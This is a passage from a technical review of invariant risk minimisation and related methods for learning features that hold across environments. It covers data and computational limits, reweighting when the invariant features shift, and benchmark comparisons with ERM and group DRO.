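where C depends on the noise and on how the data are distributed. With more than 2n* examples, some estimator recovers the invariant directions with an error that shrinks as n grows. With fewer than n*/2, every estimator has an error above a fixed constant on some problem. Replacing a = 1 and 2 by a = 1 and 1.1 makes γ ten times smaller, so it multiplies the data needed by 100. If a does not differ at all, no amount of data is enough.

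Besides a large γ, the threshold requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, because a single spurious feature can make γ large while the others hardly change. This takes at least d - k + 1 environments, the same number as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

In simulations with 4 invariant features among 20, the algorithm correctly identified 20% of the invariant features when γ was 0.1, no better than guessing, and all of them when γ was 0.6. Using ten times as many examples raised the share from 70% to 100%. The default set-up had only four environments, whereas the theorem would require 17. The algorithm probably succeeded with four because choosing among individual coordinates is easier than choosing among arbitrary directions.

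Counting data sources can also overstate how much the training environments vary. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, treat metadata such as the camera or the country as a noisy stand-in for environment labels. Bird pictures from Portugal and Spain may have nearly the same mix of birds and backgrounds, while pictures from Iceland may have a different mix. Their method therefore selects sources on which the model is uncertain on average, and people label pictures from those sources.

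### A conditional computational barrier

Even when there is enough data, finding the invariant features might take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a number of examples polynomial in the problem size. They prove that any polynomial-time algorithm that did about as well on these problems would also solve another problem that they assume is hard.

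The problem assumed to be hard is finding a hidden combination of a few variables, out of very many, that predicts a label. It is thought to be hard in a similar way to the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Many researchers believe planted clique is hard, though nobody has proved it. Zhou and colleagues state that their assumption does not follow from known results about planted clique, so the barrier is weaker than one that assumes only that planted clique is hard.

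The construction draws data from the assumed hard problem separately for each environment, then adds one spurious coordinate equal to μ_e·y plus noise, where μ_e differs between environments. This coordinate is easy to find because its covariance with the label also differs between environments. Finding the hidden combination remains hard, but it would be just as hard without the spurious coordinate. The theorem is therefore more about the difficulty of finding useful features at all than about the difficulty of telling invariant features from spurious ones.

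The simulations have a similar limitation. Exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method tested. But there are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features out of 20, so a computer can check them all at this size.

With more structure, the search becomes unnecessary. Wang and colleagues study linear models in which environments differ by random amounts added to the input variables. They prove that two environments can be enough to identify the label's causes, however many variables there are, and that a gradient method then converges to the right model. Their method, NegDRO, minimises the worst weighted combination of the environments' risks, as group DRO does, but allows negative weights. With two environments, weights that sum to one and a lower limit of -g on each weight, the objective works out as

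average risk + (½ + g)·|R_1 - R_2|,

so a large g pushes the risks towards equality. This does not contradict the barrier, which concerns worst-case problems without such structure.

### When the invariant features shift too

Risk extrapolation (REx), a method by Krueger and colleagues, penalises differences in risk between training environments. This is sensible only if the invariant classifier does equally well in all of them. In the earlier example, where pictures were mostly sharp in environment A and mostly blurry in B, the invariant classifier's errors were 7.5% and 27.5%. A classifier that used the background on blurry pictures had an error of 9.5% in both, so REx would select that one instead.

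Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, reweight the examples before comparing risks, so that the invariant features have the same distribution in both environments. One choice is to weight each example by how common its invariant features are in the *other* environment. In the example, sharp pictures then get a weight of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, and blurry ones the reverse. Sharp and blurry pictures now count equally in both environments:

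| Classifier | Reweighted error in A | Reweighted error in B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape always | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Background when blurry | 27.5% | 7.5% |

Only the shape classifier passes the test. Wong and colleagues prove that a linear regression model with equal reweighted risks across environments puts no weight on the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the reweighted environments differ enough.

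The weights depend on the invariant features, which are still to be found, so Wong and colleagues alternate between estimating how common the current features are and retraining the classifier with the resulting weights. They report better results than widely used baselines on Coloured MNIST and on standard domain-generalisation datasets when the invariant features shift. In principle, IRM avoids REx's problem because it compares the best predictions rather than the risks, but they find that it needs more data under such shifts.

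### Results on benchmarks

IRM's best-known success is on the original Coloured MNIST, where Ahuja and colleagues reported a 50% advantage over ERM. It did no better than ERM on the variant in which the digit is fully informative about the label. Broader comparisons did more damage to its reputation. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM, using the networks and data augmentation of the time, matched the best specialised methods on domain-generalisation benchmarks. The environments in these benchmarks are mostly different styles or sources of images. A year later, IRM also showed no consistent advantage on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts.

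Results from 2026 are more favourable. Zhou and colleagues compared methods at two levels of what they call diversity, and report worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Diversity | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | low | 54% | 61% | not reported |
| Coloured MNIST | high | 76% | 84% | not reported |
| CelebA | low | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA | high | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | low | 68% | 74% | 79% |
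| Waterbirds | high | 84% | 86% | 87% |

These results support the theory less than they appear to. In the low-diversity version of Coloured MNIST, γ is zero, so the environments contain no information about which feature is spurious. IRM still beat ERM by 7 points there, so the gain must come from something else, such as the penalty acting as ordinary regularisation. For CelebA and Waterbirds, the researchers created "high diversity" by reducing the spurious correlation shared by the environments from 0.9 to zero. That change would improve ERM whether or not diversity matters, and ERM did improve, by 13 and 16 points.

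*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test. It used three text datasets, of book reviews, news articles and film plots, and added a shortcut to each in three different ways. One way was to insert a word that agreed with the label on 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and 0% at test time. The researchers trained a single linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 whose weights they left unchanged. In all nine cases, IRM was more accurate than ERM on the reversed test data, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, and less accurate on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

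This experiment is close to the setting where the theory predicts success. The final layer is linear, the shortcut is a single feature, its strength clearly differs between the two environments, and it reverses completely at test time. The experiment shows the practical penalty can work on real text representations in these conditions. It does not test a network that learns its own features, where Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear counterexample applies.

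Researchers disagree about how to interpret the contrast with the older benchmarks. Some think IRM works only on artificial problems, while others think the benchmarks lack the shifts it addresses or do not reveal them in training. Zhou and colleagues lean towards the second view because they see a few strongly shifting spurious features in Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, but many subtle, hard-to-detect shifts in broader benchmarks. An earlier study by Dranker and colleagues, cited by Grunenwald and colleagues, supports them. It tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in the strength of a known bias.

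That result also weakens the practical case for IRM. People who can build environments around a known shortcut could often label the shortcut and balance the groups instead. IRM would be most useful for shortcuts that nobody has identified, but then its success depends on whether the shortcut's correlation with the label happens to vary across the available environments.
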